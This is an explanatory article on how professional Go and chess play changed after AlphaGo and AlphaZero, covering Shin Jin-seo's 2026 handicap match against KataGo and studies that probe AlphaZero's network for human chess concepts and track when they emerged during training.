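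The remaining evidence is testimony. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) mentions, as an anecdotal observation, that top-level players advance the h-pawn (a rook's pawn) more often. The Decoder reports that Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called AlphaZero an inspiration for his transformation as a player. Carlsen is well placed to say what influenced him, but his account is not a measurement of how he plays.

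### Understanding or imitation

Players can copy an opening without knowing why it works, but copying alone should not help them once the game leaves the copied line. Shin and colleagues relied on this in several checks in their 2023 study. When they removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, the remaining moves had still improved. Replies played just after an opponent departed from KataGo's choice had also improved. So had moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games have reached a new sequence of moves by move 21.

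The team made two more checks on novelty. After 2016, new moves that differed from KataGo's choice also came earlier in the game. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the team added 600,000 moves from AI games to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's victory. If players had been repeating moves they had seen programs play, many of their "new" moves should have stopped counting as new.

These results rule out players reproducing whole openings from memory, but they are weaker evidence against copying local patterns. A Go player can replay a memorised corner sequence on a board whose other three corners resemble nothing in the database, and the game will still count as new. A mismatch with KataGo's first choice also does not show that a player was thinking independently, because KataGo often rates several moves almost equally and the player may have learned from a different program.

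In the 2020 study by Shin and colleagues, the gap between human players and the program narrowed only in the first 50 moves, and moves 51 to 140 were no better than before AlphaGo. Memorising openings would produce this pattern, but real understanding of the opening might too, if the middle game depends mostly on calculation, which players can't learn in the same way by studying a program's moves.

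That study proposes that professionals improved once they could see the "reasoning process" of the programs and not just their moves. This description is generous, because Leela Zero gives win rates and likely continuations but no reasons. A player can work out why a move is good by trying alternatives and seeing the win rate fall. But a player can also simply look up the program's move in any position, whereas AlphaGo's game records covered only a few. Either use would lead to better play after October 2017. An experiment with chess grandmasters, described later, tests for understanding more directly by giving them positions they haven't seen.

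### Shin Jin-seo's games in 2026

Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, played an exhibition game against Demis Hassabis in Seoul on 29 April 2026, at an event marking ten years since AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. Hassabis played Black and invaded at a 3-3 point. Kim judged that Shin's move 18 resembled AlphaGo's move 37. The game ended after 29 moves, when the ten-minute limit ran out. It is weak evidence that human players adopted AlphaGo's strategies, because the occasion invited a tribute and Hassabis is an amateur. At another event that day, Lee said that most of the room for human creativity in Go had disappeared.

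In July Shin played three games against KataGo under conditions that favoured him heavily. He had Black and a two-stone handicap, which programs valued at about 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning. He had five hours per game, followed by a single 30-second overtime period, as Kyunghyang Shinmun reports. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, running on four consumer graphics cards, and Yangcheng Evening News adds that it could not compute during Shin's turns. The results come from International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*:

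| Game | Date | Winner | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin | 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 |

The match does not show that humans have caught up. KataGo won back about 14 points of the head start in game 2 and 7 in game 3. Shin said before the match that nobody can currently beat such a program in an even game. Afterwards, he said in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) that he still couldn't be confident of winning regularly with a two-stone handicap. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a 9 dan professional, thought that without ten years of training with AI, even three stones would have been difficult. He may be right, but this can't be tested.

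The individual games show more about how Shin uses what he has learned. In game 1, KataGo's second move was a distant approach to a corner. The television commentator, who coaches the national team, said he had never seen the move before. Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* later described Shin as shaken by it, which would fit a player who depends on prepared lines. But Segye Ilbo's report on the day of the game said he played calmly and stayed ahead until the middle game, and blamed a mistake at move 90.

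Game 2 is the clearest case of a player reproducing moves from memory. When KataGo invaded at a 3-3 point, Shin steered into the AlphaGo joseki and chose a complicated version of it. The first 53 moves settled a quarter of the board and took about five minutes, too little time for anyone to work out such a sequence. Memorised play can therefore run far past move 20, where Shin and colleagues had assumed that memorising the best moves was no longer feasible. But Shin also had a reason for choosing the sequence, since a settled corner left KataGo less of the board in which to create complications. Later he cut through a large white group in the centre and won the resulting fight, despite having promised to avoid fighting. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* quotes him as saying that he made the cut only because he had time left on his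 clock.

In game 3, Shin deliberately abandoned his preparation. KataGo opened on a 3-4 point, and he knew a reply that had always led to similar games with a very high win rate in practice. He spent 2 minutes 25 seconds and played something else. He told Kyunghyang Shinmun that KataGo would have known how to continue but he did not, and that he liked his position after the opening. In a later skirmish, he knowingly accepted a small loss to keep the game simple, a decision Park singled out for praise.

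Shin based both decisions on what suited a human with a lead against an opponent that calculates better. That can't be learned from the program's top move, so a player who only copied its first choices would have had no reason to make either decision. The handicap made such choices less risky because he could lose a few points and still win. He said that in an even game he could hardly win by defending and would have to go back to fighting.

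## How researchers tested whether AlphaZero's network encodes human chess concepts

A grandmaster can see from AlphaZero's games that it often chooses active pieces over extra material, but the games alone can't show whether anything inside the program corresponds to "active pieces". McGrath and colleagues therefore tested whether they could recover familiar concepts, such as material, mobility or king safety, from the network's activations.

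Researchers used a method called concept probing, in which they trained a small separate model, the probe, to predict a chess property of a position using only the activations from one layer of the network. If the probe is accurate on positions it wasn't trained on, the layer contains that property in a form the probe can use. Most of the debate about the method concerns how much of that accuracy comes from what the network represents and how much from what the probe learns to compute.

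### A concept as a function of the position

When chess players talk about the bishop pair, they mean that one side still has both bishops, and usually also that this is an advantage. A bishop stays on squares of one colour all game, so a player with a single bishop can never attack half the board with it. McGrath and colleagues kept the definition and left out the advice. In their study a concept is a function that takes a position $z^0$ and returns a number. For the bishop pair, the function is

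$$c(z^0) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the side to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Other concepts return whole numbers, such as the difference in pawns, or continuous values, such as Stockfish's overall score for a position.

Stockfish 8 supplied many of these functions ready-made, because its programmers had already written human chess ideas into its evaluation as code. McGrath and colleagues list 93 functions taken from it. They include the total score and its main terms:

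- **Material** adds up the values of the pieces.
- **Imbalance** gives a bonus for certain combinations of pieces, the bishop pair above all.
- **Mobility** counts the safe squares the pieces can move to.
- **Space** measures how much of the centre a side controls securely.
- **Threats** scores attacks on the opponent's weak points.
- **King safety** scores danger to the king.

Stockfish computes each term once for the middlegame and once for the endgame, then blends the two values according to the material left on the board (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023, *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*).

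McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116 functions themselves. Most of their published examples are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the side to move is in check, can capture the opponent's queen, has a pawn pinned to its king, or could be checkmated on the opponent's next move.

Defining concepts this way lets a computer label any number of positions without asking a human, but each function fixes one version of an idea. "King safety" in this study means the value that Stockfish's formula returns, and a strong player might disagree with the formula. The study also can't include ideas that players use but nobody has written as a formula, such as a position being "easier to play" for White. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a later paper that extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, needed a different definition for this reason. It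 defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that a vector in the network's activations can represent.

### Training and scoring a probe

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a large database of human games, and computed the concept values and AlphaZero's activations for every position. They then removed duplicates and, for each continuous concept, sampled 100,000 positions to train the probe, 30,000 to tune it and 30,000 to test it.

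For yes-or-no concepts, the team used equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Most positions are not checks, so a probe for "in check" could otherwise be right most of the time by always predicting no. Some properties are rare in human games, which limited the number of examples, and the smallest training set had 50,363 positions.

The probe gives each activation in a layer a weight, multiplies, and adds up the results. With $z^l$ for the activations of layer $l$, it has one of two forms:

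$$g_w(z^l) = w^{\top}[z^l, 1] \quad \text{(continuous concepts)}$$

$$g_w(z^l) = \sigma\big(w^{\top}[z^l, 1]\big) \quad \text{(yes-or-no concepts)}$$

The extra 1 gives the probe a constant term. The logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that an output above 0.5 can count as a yes. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$L\big(g_w(z^l),\, c(z^0)\big) + \lambda |w|$$

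where $L$ is the squared error between the probe's output and the true concept value, and $|w|$ is the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. Only the probe's weights change. AlphaZero's own weights stay as they were.

The term $\lambda |w|$ is a sparsity penalty that grows with the size of the weights, so an activation that barely helps the probe's predictions ends up with a weight of exactly zero. Without the penalty, the probe could easily fit chance patterns in the sample, because it has 16,384 activations and only 100,000 training positions, or about six positions per weight. The team chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on positions held back from training.

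They scored continuous concepts by the coefficient of determination on the test positions:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(c_i - g_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(c_i - \bar{c}\big)^2}$$

Here $c_i$ is the true value for position $i$, $g_i$ is the probe's prediction, and $\bar{c}$ is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that does no better than answering with the average every time scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts they used the share of correct answers, rescaled so that guessing scores 0:

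$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{share correct} - 1$$

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a layer had three activations instead of 16,384, and training on the bishop pair had produced the weights 6, 0 and 0 with a constant of −3. Four test positions might then come out like this:

| Test position | Activations | Probe's output | Probe's answer | Has the bishop pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
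| A | 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 | σ(2.4) = 0.92 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.4, 0.7, 0.1 | σ(−0.6) = 0.35 | No | Yes |
| C | 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 | σ(−1.2) = 0.23 | No | No |
| D | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | σ(−2.4) = 0.08 | No | No |

The probe gets three of the four right, so it scores 2 × 0.75 − 1, or 0.5. It gives zero weight to the second and third activations because of the sparsity penalty. If $\lambda$ were 0.001, a weight of 0.5 on the second activation would increase the penalty by 0.0005, and training would add that weight only if it reduced the average squared error by more than 0.0005.

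McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer, and repeated this at many training checkpoints. For 209 concepts and 20 layers, one checkpoint takes 4,180 probes. They plotted each concept's scores as a surface, with layers on one axis and training steps on the other, and called this a what–when–where plot.

### The board already contains the answer

It is odd that a probe should do better on layer 10 than on the board itself. Every concept is a function of the position, which is the network's input, so the input already contains all the information needed to compute the concept. Later layers can't add any, because a fixed calculation can't create information about its input.

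The probe can only multiply its inputs by weights and add them up, which is enough to detect some concepts but not others. The bishop pair is one of the easy ones. A probe on the raw board can put a weight of 1 on every square of the grid that marks the player's own bishops, and detect the pair whenever the total exceeds 1.5. This rule is always right, except in the rare case where a pawn has been promoted to a second bishop on the same colour of square. A high score for the bishop pair would therefore be almost no evidence of what AlphaZero had learned.

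A slightly different question about bishops defeats every such rule. Suppose each side has one bishop left, and we want to know whether the two stand on squares of opposite colours. Chess players care about this because endings with opposite-coloured bishops are notoriously hard to win. Let the probe add $u_L$ to its total if White's bishop is on a light square and $u_D$ if it is on a dark one, and likewise $v_L$ or $v_D$ for Black's bishop. The four possible totals are:

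| | Black's bishop on light | Black's bishop on dark |
|---|---|---|
| **White's bishop on light** | $u_L + v_L$ (same colour) | $u_L + v_D$ (opposite colours) |
| **White's bishop on dark** | $u_D + v_L$ (opposite colours) | $u_D + v_D$ (same colour) |

The two "opposite" totals add up to $u_L + u_D + v_L + v_D$, and so do the two "same" totals. So no choice of probe weights can put both "opposite" totals above a threshold and both "same" totals below it.

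A neural network can compute whether White's and Black's bishops are on different colours because it sets negative numbers to zero between its additions. Let $x$ be 1 if White's bishop is on a light square and 0 if it isn't, and let $y$ be the same for Black's. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y-x)$ is 1 when the colours differ and 0 when they match. If some layer computes this number, a probe on that layer needs only one weight to detect bishops on different colours. The layer has no more information than the board, but it has already done the nonlinear step that a linear probe can't do.

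McGrath and colleagues formalize this with predictive V-information, which measures how much information an observer with limited methods can extract from data. For an observer restricted to linear functions, it is proportional to the $r^2$ of the best linear probe, so a score that rises from layer to layer means the network is making the concept more accessible. From here on, a layer "encodes" a concept if a probe predicts the concept better from that layer's activations than from the raw board or from a control.

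### Whether the probe does the work itself

The probe is a trained model too, so a good score might reflect what the probe learned rather than what AlphaZero learned. McGrath and colleagues made three comparisons to check this.

The researchers trained the same probes on the raw board to identify concepts, such as the bishop pair, that a probe can detect without the network. They also probed AlphaZero before its first training step, when its weights were still random. This second check was needed because even random weights will produce some combinations of squares that a probe can use. The input consists of 119 grids of 64 squares, or 7,616 numbers, and a layer turns them into 16,384. If probes do better on the trained network than on the random one, the difference must come from training.

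Finally, the researchers trained probes to predict random labels unrelated to the positions. The scores were all zero. A positive score would have meant a flaw in the procedure, because a probe that had only memorised its training examples would fail on the test positions.

These comparisons don't rule out the possibility that the probe, rather than AlphaZero, is computing the concept. For example, some activations in a layer might mark the squares a bishop attacks, and others might mark where the enemy queen stands. A sufficiently powerful probe could combine the two into "can capture the queen", even if AlphaZero never does. Random labels wouldn't expose this, because the probe would be computing a real property of the board. To limit this problem, the team used a linear probe, which can't do much computing of its own.

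A linear probe can miss a concept that the network holds in a more complicated form, as Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) explain in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*. Researchers still disagree about whether missing a concept is worse than overstating its presence. Pálsson and Björnsson tried a linear probe, a small neural network and a set of decision trees on Stockfish's network, and concluded that linear probes are a somewhat unreliable guide to how important a concept is to a program. They also describe a way to check low scores, which is to train a dedicated model to predict the concept directly from the board and treat its accuracy as the ceiling. Such a model may need about as much data as the original network. The three comparisons by McGrath and colleagues all guard against scores that are too high, so their high scores are easier to interpret than their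 low ones.

### Which concepts appeared, and in which layers

In the trained network, probe accuracy for many concepts was low on the raw board, rose quickly through the early layers and then levelled off, typically after about layer 10. The most prominent example is Stockfish's total score, which a linear probe predicted after ten layers with an $r^2$ above 0.75, so the probe's typical error was less than half the typical spread of the scores.

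That number could come largely from piece counting, so it doesn't show that AlphaZero had rediscovered Stockfish's whole list of chess ideas. Pálsson and Björnsson later divided up the variation in the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 14.1 among its terms. Material accounted for 57% of it, imbalance for 8%, and a term for how winnable the position is, which also depends partly on material, for 15%. A probe that recovered only these terms, which total 80%, could pass 0.75 without picking up mobility, threats or king safety. The comparison is rough because they used a later version of Stockfish and different positions, but the scores for individual terms are still better evidence than the score for the total.

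Whether a piece is under threat depends on where the attacker stands, how it moves, what is in the way and what defends the target. A weighted sum over the raw board can't capture these relations, so the network has to compute them. The probes' scores for Stockfish's threats term rose over the early layers, as one would expect if the network was computing threats step by step.

The probe's score for whether the opponent could deliver checkmate next move kept rising through the whole network instead of levelling off. Answering this question means considering a move that hasn't been played yet, so McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network arguably encodes some one-step planning even without the search.

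The network's design explains part of the early climb. Each block's two convolutions carry information only two squares. A rook's effect therefore needs four blocks to cross the seven squares to the opposite edge, so a concept that depends on long-range pieces can't be complete in the first layers. But this limit accounts for only about four of the ten layers, so the rest of the climb must have another cause.

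Some concepts were harder to detect in the later layers of the well-trained network. The probes predicted Stockfish's material score less well from those layers than from earlier ones, and they could recover imbalance from early layers but not from the last one. AlphaZero may still use material in the later layers. The last layer only has to support a choice of move and an estimate of who will win, and by then the network may have combined the piece count with other considerations in a way that a linear probe can't separate.

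Many concepts about pawns were poorly predicted throughout. This is surprising, since human players treat pawn structure as one of the foundations of strategy, and Stockfish's programmers gave it its own term. AlphaZero may ignore these features, judge pawns by criteria that don't match the human definitions, or store the human version in a form that linear probes can't detect. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations, though a ceiling of the kind Pálsson and Björnsson describe would have helped.

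Probing gave a fairly good account of human ideas in the first half of the network but left most of the second half unexplained, because nearly all of the 209 concepts became no easier to detect after about layer 10. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the remaining ten layers either select moves or compute features outside their set of concepts.

These results all come from positions in human games. AlphaZero's own games reach other kinds of positions, and the study doesn't show that the probes would score as well on those. The team published the same plots for a second network, trained from a different random start, so the results don't depend on a single training run.

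### Searching without a list of concepts

A probe can only find what a researcher has thought to look for. To get around this, McGrath and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that looks for recurring patterns without any labels. They took the 256 numbers that a layer produces for each square, over many positions, and arranged them as the rows of a large matrix $Z$. The method approximates it as

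$$Z \approx \Omega F$$

where $F$ holds a small number of fixed patterns, each 256 numbers long, and $\Omega$ records how strongly each pattern is present on each square. No entry in either matrix may be negative. Patterns can therefore only add to one another and never cancel, which tends to make them easier to interpret as separate parts. The network's activations suit the method because each layer has already set negative values to zero.

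A researcher can then colour the squares of any position by the strength of one pattern and try to work out what the pattern marks. The team found several patterns that a human could interpret, and put the full set online for others to examine. This method usefully supplements the probes because it doesn't require researchers to define chess concepts in advance. But its evidence is weaker in one way, because a person has to interpret the coloured squares and may see meaning that isn't there.

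Most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. The probes also found nothing more in those layers, so a short list of concepts isn't the only reason for the gap. McGrath and colleagues call for new methods to address it.

The Alignment Forum post *[Linkpost] Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* also expresses concern about the dependence on hand-written concepts. It describes the study as a significant improvement in interpreting game-playing and similar agents, but expresses doubt that the approach will extend to fuzzier fields where nobody can write reliable formulas for the concepts. Chess is unusual in having so many formulas ready for reuse.

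### The same test on other programs

Researchers can check whether AlphaZero's resemblance to human chess is an accident of one network by looking for it in other programs. In 2023, Pálsson and Björnsson studied Stockfish, which by then had a neural network as an alternative to its hand-written evaluation. This let them probe the network for the terms it had replaced. The network is far shallower than AlphaZero's, and after its first layer it sends a position down one of eight paths depending on how many pieces are left. Pálsson and Björnsson probed the input and the first hidden layer, using 100,000 positions.

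Every term's score rose from the input to the hidden layer. The score for the "winnable" term more than quadrupled, while the score for space hardly changed. Material was easy to recover at every stage of the game. The results for king safety and threats agreed poorly with the hand-written terms, although the network clearly evaluates attacks on the king well.

This supports the AlphaZero result, but it is a weaker test. Pálsson and Björnsson compared the layer with the raw input rather than with an untrained network, so random mixing could account for some of the increase. In their 2024 study they moved the probe one layer deeper, reasoning that after a single layer a probe can still pick up information from the input that doesn't come from training.

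In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), Hammersborg and Strümke made the method usable by groups without DeepMind's resources. They built a small chess agent that teaches itself and probed it for concepts as it trained. Such work matters because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the original measurements.

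Pálsson and Björnsson summarise two studies of other games that bear on the unexplained later layers. Tomlin and colleagues took keywords from move-by-move commentary on Go games and probed a Go network for them. Simple patterns of stones were easier to find in the earlier layers, and the commentators' more abstract terms were easier to find in the later ones. In an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, concepts about long-term planning appeared in the middle layers and concepts about short-term endgame planning in the last ones. AlphaZero's later chess layers may also hold ideas that players would recognise in conversation but that nobody has put into a formula, though the only evidence for this is an analogy with other games and networks.

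More recent work has tried to find such ideas with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations $x$ from a dictionary of features. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) writes the reconstruction as

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction in the space of activations, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature for the current position, and $b$ is a constant. Training typically minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once. This penalty limits how many features describe one position, whereas the one McGrath and colleagues used limits how many activations a probe uses to find one concept. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), a study of a network trained on the board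 game Othello, argues that autoencoders can separate finer and overlapping features that a linear probe would miss. As with matrix factorisation, somebody still has to work out what each feature means.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* applied the technique to language models trained on chess and Othello, at a layer where linear probes already worked well, and recovered facts about the board such as where the pieces stood. These models receive a game as a list of moves, so they have to learn to reconstruct the board. Finding piece locations in AlphaZero wouldn't show that it had learned anything, because they are part of its input.

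Leela Chess Zero, the open program built on AlphaZero's design, is a closer match. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, trained autoencoders on its activations along good and bad lines of play and looked for features that distinguished the two. The method covers the search, which the original probing study left out, as well as the network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses transcoders, which approximate part of a layer's calculation instead of just describing its result. With these, a researcher can try to trace how one feature produces another, whereas a probe can only show that a concept is present. But a map of which layer computes what in Leela can't be assumed to hold for AlphaZero, because Leela's recent networks are transformers, in which every square can draw directly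 on every other square, while AlphaZero's convolutions carry information across the board layer by layer.

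## When AlphaZero learned each concept

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's chess network at many training checkpoints to estimate when it began to encode each concept. If the probe for a concept fails at step 8,000 and succeeds at step 64,000, the network began to encode that concept somewhere in between. Most of the human concepts that the probes could find appeared in the first eighth of training, which ran for a million steps, and the first to appear were piece values, which human beginners also learn first.

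### Reading a date from a what–when–where plot

A what–when–where plot shows how well a probe predicts a concept at every layer and training step. For Stockfish's total score, the probe's $r^2$ is low on the raw board throughout training. In the network's layers, it stays low from step 0 until about step 16,000 and then climbs. From step 64,000 the $r^2$ at layer 10 is above 0.75, and after about step 128,000 further training hardly changes it.

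McGrath and colleagues used the same human games for every checkpoint. AlphaZero's own games change as it improves, so if they had used those, a rising score might have reflected changes in the positions rather than in the network.

The training step at which the network learned this concept depends on the threshold. It is about 16,000 if any clear rise counts, 64,000 if $r^2$ has to reach 0.75, and 128,000 if the curve has to level off. McGrath and colleagues accept that no value between 0 and 1 shows that a concept is definitely present, and they find a sharp jump more convincing than any particular score. Scores for many concepts are low in every layer until around 32,000 steps, when they jump.

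Nearly all the training steps the study gives as dates belong to a doubling series (2,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000), which suggests that the team compared checkpoints spaced by doubling. If so, a concept dated "from 32,000" could have appeared any time after 16,000.

Some concepts, such as the number of pieces a player has, have no learning date because a probe can recover them from the raw board and from every layer at every stage of training. Probe scores can also fall during training. The score for Stockfish's threats term rises and then declines as AlphaZero gets stronger, and the material score in the later layers starts to drop after about 100,000 steps.

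All these dates are for the network alone, without search. The full program may have been able to use a concept earlier, because in the AlphaZero-style program for Hex, the search found concepts before the network encoded them.

### When concepts began to predict the evaluation

A probe can find a concept in a layer even if the concept has no bearing on who the network thinks is winning. McGrath and colleagues therefore fitted another model, which ignores the activations and predicts the value output directly from human concepts:

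$$\hat{v}(z^0) = \tanh\big(w^{\top}[c(z^0), 1]\big)$$

Here $c(z^0)$ is a list of concept values for the position, and $w$ holds one weight per concept plus a constant. The tanh function maps the weighted sum to a value between −1 and 1, as it does at the end of the value network. For each checkpoint, the team fitted the weights on 100,000 positions to minimise the average absolute difference between $\hat{v}$ and the network's own value.

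The researchers first used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens to predict AlphaZero's value for a position. If the fitted weights were 0.2 for a pawn and 0.6 for a knight, an extra pawn in an otherwise level position would predict a value of tanh(0.2), or about 0.20, and an extra knight would predict 0.54. A knight would be worth three pawns, because its weight is three times as large. Chess beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine, and AlphaZero's ratios settled close to these after about 128,000 training steps.

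The team then used six of Stockfish's terms, each divided by its standard deviation so that the weights could be compared. Together with the openings described below, the results give this order:

| Training step | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | The weights for material and space first differ detectably from zero |
| After 8,000 | The weights for king safety, threats and mobility first differ detectably from zero |
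| 16,000 | Material begins to matter, according to the 2021 preprint |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network adopts standard openings |
| 32,000 onwards | King safety, threats and mobility gain substantial weight |
| 128,000 | Piece values are close to the conventional ones |

The entries for 2,000 and 8,000 come from the 2022 journal version of McGrath and colleagues' paper, which reports statistical tests across three training runs. Its results for material are compatible with the preprint's, because a weight can differ detectably from zero long before it is large. But the two versions conflict on space, which the preprint describes as emerging late and the journal version puts among the first concepts to appear.

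The date when AlphaZero learned the concept of material depends on the criterion used. Material's weight is detectable at 2,000 training steps and noticeable at 16,000. McGrath and colleagues describe the concept as largely learned between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, but the piece values don't settle until 128,000. A claim that AlphaZero learned one concept before another is therefore only meaningful if both dates use the same criterion.

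The date of 32,000 training steps for the more sophisticated concepts is better supported, because the regression weights and the probe scores rise at about the same time. The regression uses the network's output and the probes use its layers, so the agreement is unlikely to be an artifact of either method. The size of each weight is less reliable because it depends on which other concepts are in the regression. A player with more pieces usually has more mobility too, so the regression splits their shared effect between the two weights. Imbalance, for example, gained a small weight at 32,000 steps and soon lost it.

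### Standard openings

For about the first 25,000 training steps, the network gave all 20 possible first moves roughly equal prior probabilities. Two moves then became dominant within about 30,000 steps: 1. e4, which advances the king's pawn two squares, and 1. d4, which does the same with the queen's pawn. The network adopted 1. e4 within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run.

Black's replies followed the same pattern. Four pawn moves that human players consider standard replies to 1. e4 together held 20% of the probability at first, as if all 20 legal moves were equally likely, and about 80% by step 60,000. When Black replied 1… e5, the network quickly came to favor both 2. d4 and the knight move 2. Nf3 early in training, but it dropped 2. d4 almost as quickly.

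McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network couldn't learn openings until it had learned roughly what the pieces were worth. A better first move gives a slightly better position, but that doesn't help a player who will soon give away a rook by mistake. The order of events fits this hypothesis, but much else changed in the network between steps 10,000 and 60,000, and the study did not test the idea, for example by supplying piece values at the start.

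The step at which AlphaZero learned each concept also depends on the training settings. The network that generated the self-play games received new weights every 1,000 steps, and McGrath and colleagues say that a faster or slower schedule would have shifted the timing. They also cut the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, to a tenth of its value after 100,000 steps, which may partly explain why several curves flatten at around 128,000. The million positions from random games that training began with can't explain why openings took 25,000 steps, because at 4,096 positions per step they ran out within 250 steps.

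Silver and colleagues had already tracked the 12 openings most popular in an online database of human games during the original 2017 run. AlphaZero discovered all 12 and played each one frequently in self-play. It overtook Stockfish, the best conventional program, after about 300,000 steps. The two runs used similar settings, so the network probably had conventional piece values and standard openings well before it could beat Stockfish.

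### Kramnik's reading of the games

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and a co-author of the study, examined games from the same period. The team played checkpoints from steps 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 against adjacent checkpoints, and Kramnik described the differences in their play before seeing any of the measurements.

The version of AlphaZero trained for 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the version trained for 16,000 steps. Kramnik thought the earlier version valued pieces crudely. It misjudged complex positions, entered bad exchanges and lost on material, while the later version valued material soundly.

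The 64,000-step version won 79 games against the 32,000-step version, drew 20 and lost one. Kramnik attributed this mainly to king safety. The earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and launched attacks of its own that failed. He also thought the later version was somewhat stronger in every respect.

The 128,000-step version was better still at judging which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted sacrificed material, defended well and won with the extra pieces. Kramnik saw less difference in positional play and endgames. The journal version gives the score as 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which adds up to 80 games instead of 100, so either a figure is wrong or some games are missing.

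Kramnik's account agrees with the regression, in which material comes first and king safety gains weight from 32,000 training steps. He gave his account before seeing the numbers, so he can't have fitted it to them. But the agreement is not very surprising, because a strong player would look first to material and king safety to explain games between weak opponents.

Kramnik also said that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactics before positional play. Tactics are short, forcing sequences that win material or give checkmate, whereas positional play seeks advantages that may not matter for many moves. McGrath and colleagues suggest that tactics came first because the priors are spread over nearly all legal moves early in training, so the search uses up its simulations within a few moves of the current position. As the priors narrow, the same number of simulations reaches further ahead, and the program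 can begin to evaluate slow plans.

To test the remark, Kramnik chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, all of them balanced. Checkpoints then played 100 games from each opening at about one second per move:

| Checkpoints | Openings | Later version won | Drawn | Later version lost | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 v 32,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 64,000 v 32,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
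| 128,000 v 64,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 128,000 v 64,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The later version had a bigger advantage in the tactical openings both times, but only by 22 and 29 Elo points. With 1,000 games per row, the 22-point difference could easily be chance. The 29-point difference probably isn't chance if the games are independent, but games from the same opening may be similar.

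The comparison is also a poor test of the claim that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. If it did, its positional gains should overtake its tactical gains at some later stage, but the comparison stops at 128,000 training steps without showing this. McGrath and colleagues call the result circumstantial evidence, which seems right.

### AlphaZero's openings and human opening history

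McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's training with about five centuries of recorded human games. They measured the variety of first moves by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of move $i$, or its share of games. Twenty equally likely moves give 4.32 bits, and always making the same move gives 0. $2^H$ is the number of equally likely moves that would give the same $H$.

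The entropy of AlphaZero's prior over the first move fell from 4.32 bits to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three training runs, equivalent to seven or eight equally likely moves. In human play, entropy rose over time. It is 0.33 bits for games from 1400 to 1800, because nearly all of them open with 1. e4. By the end of the twentieth century, it had reached 1.87 bits in top-level play, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves.

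Part of this contrast comes from what the two records contain. AlphaZero's record starts with its first random games. The human record has only 135 games from before 1800, by people who already knew how to play, so it omits the stage at which a beginner might try anything. It also pools many players, and a population can become more varied even if each member sticks to a favourite move. AlphaZero's final figure is probably too high as a measure of its preferences, because random noise in self-play keeps some probability on every move.

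AlphaZero didn't repeat the human order of discovery. It took up 1. d4 and 1. e4 at about the same time, whereas human players overwhelmingly played 1. e4 for centuries before the alternatives became common.

### Differences between training runs

AlphaZero's opening preferences also differ from one training run to another. The Ruy Lopez opening begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. Black's traditional reply is 3… a6. Experts thought the alternative, 3… Nf6 (the Berlin defence), was slightly worse until Kramnik championed it. Many players now consider the two about equally good.

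McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random weights. By the end of training, two runs assigned the Berlin prior probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9%, and the other two assigned 3… a6 prior probabilities of 89.2% and 85.8%. The researchers take the split as support for the view that neither move is clearly better.

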